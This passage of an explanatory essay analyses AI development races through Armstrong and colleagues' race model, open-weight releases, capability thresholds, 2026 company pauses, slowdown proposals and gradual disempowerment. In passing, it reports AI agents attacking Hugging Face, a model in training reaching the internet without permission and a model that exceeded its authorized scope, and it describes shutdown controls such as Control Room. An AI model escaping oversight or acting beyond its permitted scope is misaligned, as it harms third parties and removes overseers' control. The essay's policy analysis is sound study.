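| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous, because a team that can't tell where it stands has to choose its precautions for an average race. When teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones cut safety to make up for their weakness. If they also know each other's capabilities, a close race becomes very dangerous.

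More teams increase the risk except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers in 2026 run their models on the same public tests and can see roughly who is ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 2013 model predicts the least safety when the lead is narrow and everyone can see it.

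Arnold's households are at the other extreme, with an enmity of 0. Nobody in Chelm minds whose golem is taller, so nobody has a reason to be reckless. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and agreeing on common aims.

### What the race model leaves out

The paper's notes list some of its simplifications: every team has the same enmity toward every other, every team knows how safe a given precaution makes it, and the teams go straight to their final choices. Real developers release new models every few months and can respond to what the others do. If one company breaks an agreement, its rivals may stop keeping it too, and this risk gives every company a reason to cooperate that a single race doesn't provide.

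Another assumption is that precautions always slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader objected that developers may have to make an AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The objection is stronger now that companies sell agents that act by themselves, because customers have little use for an agent that ignores their instructions.

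Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks safety can help a company compete, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the model's terms, precautions would then add to a team's score. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which draws other companies into both races. He also considers Anthropic's own safety standard badly inadequate, so winning the safety race might not be worth much.

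The results also depend on who suffers from a disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster affects all teams equally. In the basic model of *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, developers who skip safety procedures save money and move faster but bear the risk personally, which is much closer to Elijah's situation on his bench.

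*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines whether the threat of a large enough shared catastrophe would make everyone slow down. In its model, players keep racing however large the catastrophe is, whereas in ordinary investment theory the risk of a costly, irreversible mistake is a reason to wait. In the simplest case, a player is certain that a rival will go ahead, so holding back would give up the prize without sparing that player the catastrophe.

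Much then depends on whether the rival really would go ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, avoiding rules that slow its own developers while trying to slow those of other countries. One of the view's four assumptions is that some other country is racing or soon will be. Two countries that believed this about each other could end up in a race neither wanted. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

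### Copies that nobody can recall

The race model ends when one team wins, but in practice developers who trail the leader keep going, and some publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. The developer of such an *open-weight* model can't recall it, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further. If every family in Chelm could copy Elijah's golem, including the word on its forehead, erasing the alef on the original would not stop the copies.

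Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports Xiaomi's claim that its newest open-weight model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The leading closed model at the time, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The three best open-weight models in Xiaomi's comparison all came from Chinese companies, and Amodei estimates that US companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

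At the pace METR's latest results suggest, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model six to twelve months behind can handle tasks between a third and a tenth as long. That is a big difference at any given time, but the same lag means that if a US company withholds a dangerous capability in September 2026, a Chinese company could publish a model with it between March and September 2027. Withholding the capability is still useful if others spend those months preparing, for example by repairing software that the model could attack.

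### Do developers stop in time?

Elijah should have chosen a stopping date while his golem was small. The equivalent for an AI developer is a *capability threshold*, a level set in advance at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

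Anthropic once promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This is very close to the race model's prediction that when a leader can see its rivals, its safety depends on how far ahead it is. The change is reasonable in one respect, since a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every developer in a close race adopts the same rule, none of them will have to pause.

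OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and on September 1 it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical one. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers was to get its full hacking abilities. Reaching the threshold changed the terms of the release but did little to delay it. This is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards but doesn't forbid any particular capability. Safety therefore depends on whether the safeguards work, and OpenAI decides whether they are good enough.

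OpenAI did stop some of its work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong:

- In August, it paused some of its most advanced training after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks.
- In September, after a model in training got onto the internet without permission, it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).
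- Later that month, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope.

The pauses led to lasting changes. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that models in advanced training no longer have internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a system OpenAI built called Control Room. The software running a model must get authorization from Control Room before the model produces any output, so staff can halt a task within 35 seconds of deciding to. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. A developer with a system like this can pause one experiment without shutting down everything else, so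 acting on a suspicion disrupts less work.

But the pauses were short. At the current pace, the time horizon grows by about 7% in 11 days. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also caused only a short delay. In December, OpenAI agreed to supply GPT-6.2 models to Grok Build, a coding tool owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The newer version of Astra was therefore on its way to outside developers about two months after the planned release of the shelved one.

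### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It had moved the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model gets most of its general abilities, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that Anthropic wants to use it to improve security and alignment, and that it will extend the delay if progress isn't good enough by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic has behaved more like Emden's rabbi, who acts before the golem is out of reach, than like Arnold's Elijah.

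UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continue during the six-week delay and will make up for some of the lost time. But dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Moving people may matter more than the delay, because it changes what the company works on after training resumes.

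Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it finishes a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the wait could get longer. The rule targets the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but its effect is probably small for now. Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9, 48 days apart. With a new frontier model every 48 days, capability researchers would have to wait 14 days to use the newest one and could use the previous one in the meantime.

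Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The blog accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would be legally risky. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors weren't very worried about the delay. The rise doesn't show that they liked it, because an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

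### Calls to slow down together

A company that slows down alone loses ground, so the people who want a slowdown mostly want it to apply to everyone. In 2026, the first large group to say so publicly was made up of the developers' own employees. By July 28, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards.

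Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. He wanted to slow down because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the problems of powerful ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that one or two extra years of this work would greatly reduce the risk.

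Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company gives independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two require cooperation from others. He also warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and made the same commitment about evaluators, and that Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

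Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without an industry agreement, but not that it would do so for long while its rivals were releasing theirs.

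President Trump objected to limits in general. The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that he promised never to "stifle" the technology, and he had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He treats a slowdown as a disadvantage to the country, which it would be if other countries didn't slow down too.

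### Agreements without enforcement

On September 29, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but these commitments don't limit how fast anyone may build. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it because it encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

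The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold talks about advanced AI, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel can stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. A joint slowdown would need much more, including a way for each side to check what the other is training.

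The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's conditions for dealing with China. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country, and to stop its companies from stealing American models or training their own on those models' outputs. He also wants cooperation on safety, but in the race model's terms, trying to hold a rival back increases enmity. He would answer that a bigger lead gives American companies room to be careful. The model also supports this, since a leader's safety rises with its lead.

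By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits that would bind their rivals. In the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would include risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a ban on training or releasing models above certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The speed limit could require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

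A few hours later, OpenAI proposed industry standards that would limit how much smarter than people an AI system may be and raise the limits as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, its measure of how well a model predicts text, and to make the first one depend on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI also said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI thinks common standards would keep careful developers from being disadvantaged.

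OpenAI plans to publish its own perplexity scores. This could backfire, because in the race model, teams take more risks when they can see how close a rival is. But the teams in the model can't make agreements. To agree on a threshold, companies need a shared way to tell who has reached it, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Embedded evaluators might avoid part of the problem, since they could check a company's precautions without telling its competitors how capable its models are.

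Critics think these proposals are too weak. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks they would do little to stop a company from writing a harmless-looking risk report or passing an undemanding test. He also says companies have been slower to give evaluators real access than they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligent AI permanently.

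Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. Mowshowitz finds the first reason less convincing because he thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause by every country would be good. If Amodei says yes, they disagree largely about whether such an agreement is possible. If he says no, they disagree about how dangerous AI is, which no treaty with China would settle. In early December, Amodei's law and OpenAI's thresholds were still proposals.

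### Who does the clay fall on?

In Arnold's version, only Elijah dies, and he is the one who waited too long. In Emden's, the rabbi fears for the whole world, including the many people who have never heard of his golem. AI can harm people who had no part in building it, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

A developer has less reason to stop when others bear most of the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running a risky model for another month earns a company $1 billion and carries a 1% chance of doing $300 billion of damage. The expected damage is $3 billion, so the company should stop the model. But if it expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $0.3 billion, and it expects to make money by carrying on. Elijah waited even though he would lose everything if the golem fell on him, and a company that bears a tenth of the damage has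 much less reason to be careful.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help. In passages Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei says AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every AI law. He also says liability can't ensure safety by itself. One reason is that there might be no court to sue in after a bad enough disaster. Another is that a company can't pay out more than it has. Even the $81 billion Anthropic raised in the largest stock market listing in history wouldn't cover the $300 billion in the example.

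### Losing control without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without an attack or a disaster to show them that something has gone wrong. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human beings. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate if a government treats them badly enough. As AI takes over this work, these institutions have less need to respond to what people want.

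People could begin to lose their influence when one company replaces its staff with AI because a competitor has done the same. As more companies do this, the government gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it has more reason to listen to the companies. People can still vote, but they can no longer pressure an employer or the state by withholding their work. The companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, and without anyone deciding that people should lose their influence.

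Kulveit and colleagues connect their argument to earlier work on competition. Critch and Russell (2023) describe institutions gradually handing control to AI because automated organizations work faster and prefer to deal with one another. In their scenario, the automated industries can eventually sustain an economy without people, and humanity dies out. Christiano (2019) thinks machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to a slow catastrophe if what they measure isn't what they care about.

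Even if no golem in Chelm ever grew taller than its owner, the town could still lose control of its golems. It might come to depend on them to bake the bread, guard the gates and keep the accounts. Any family could erase the alef on its own golem's forehead, but it would be ruined if the other families kept theirs. The families would all have to stop together, and by then the town council might be listening mainly to the owners of the most golems.

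*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this argument along with a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI wears down economic and political systems until they are liable to collapse. It points out that both scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is questionable because AI needs chips, electricity, investors and stable governments. A society in serious trouble might stop providing them, and AI progress would slow before people had lost everything.

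The objection weakens Kasirzadeh's scenario, which leads to a breakdown, more than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. In theirs, the economy can keep growing while people lose their influence over it, so the money and electricity for AI needn't run out. Someone would have to interrupt AI's progress deliberately. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, both times because its agents had visibly gone where they weren't supposed to. Gradual disempowerment might never give anyone such an obvious reason to stop.
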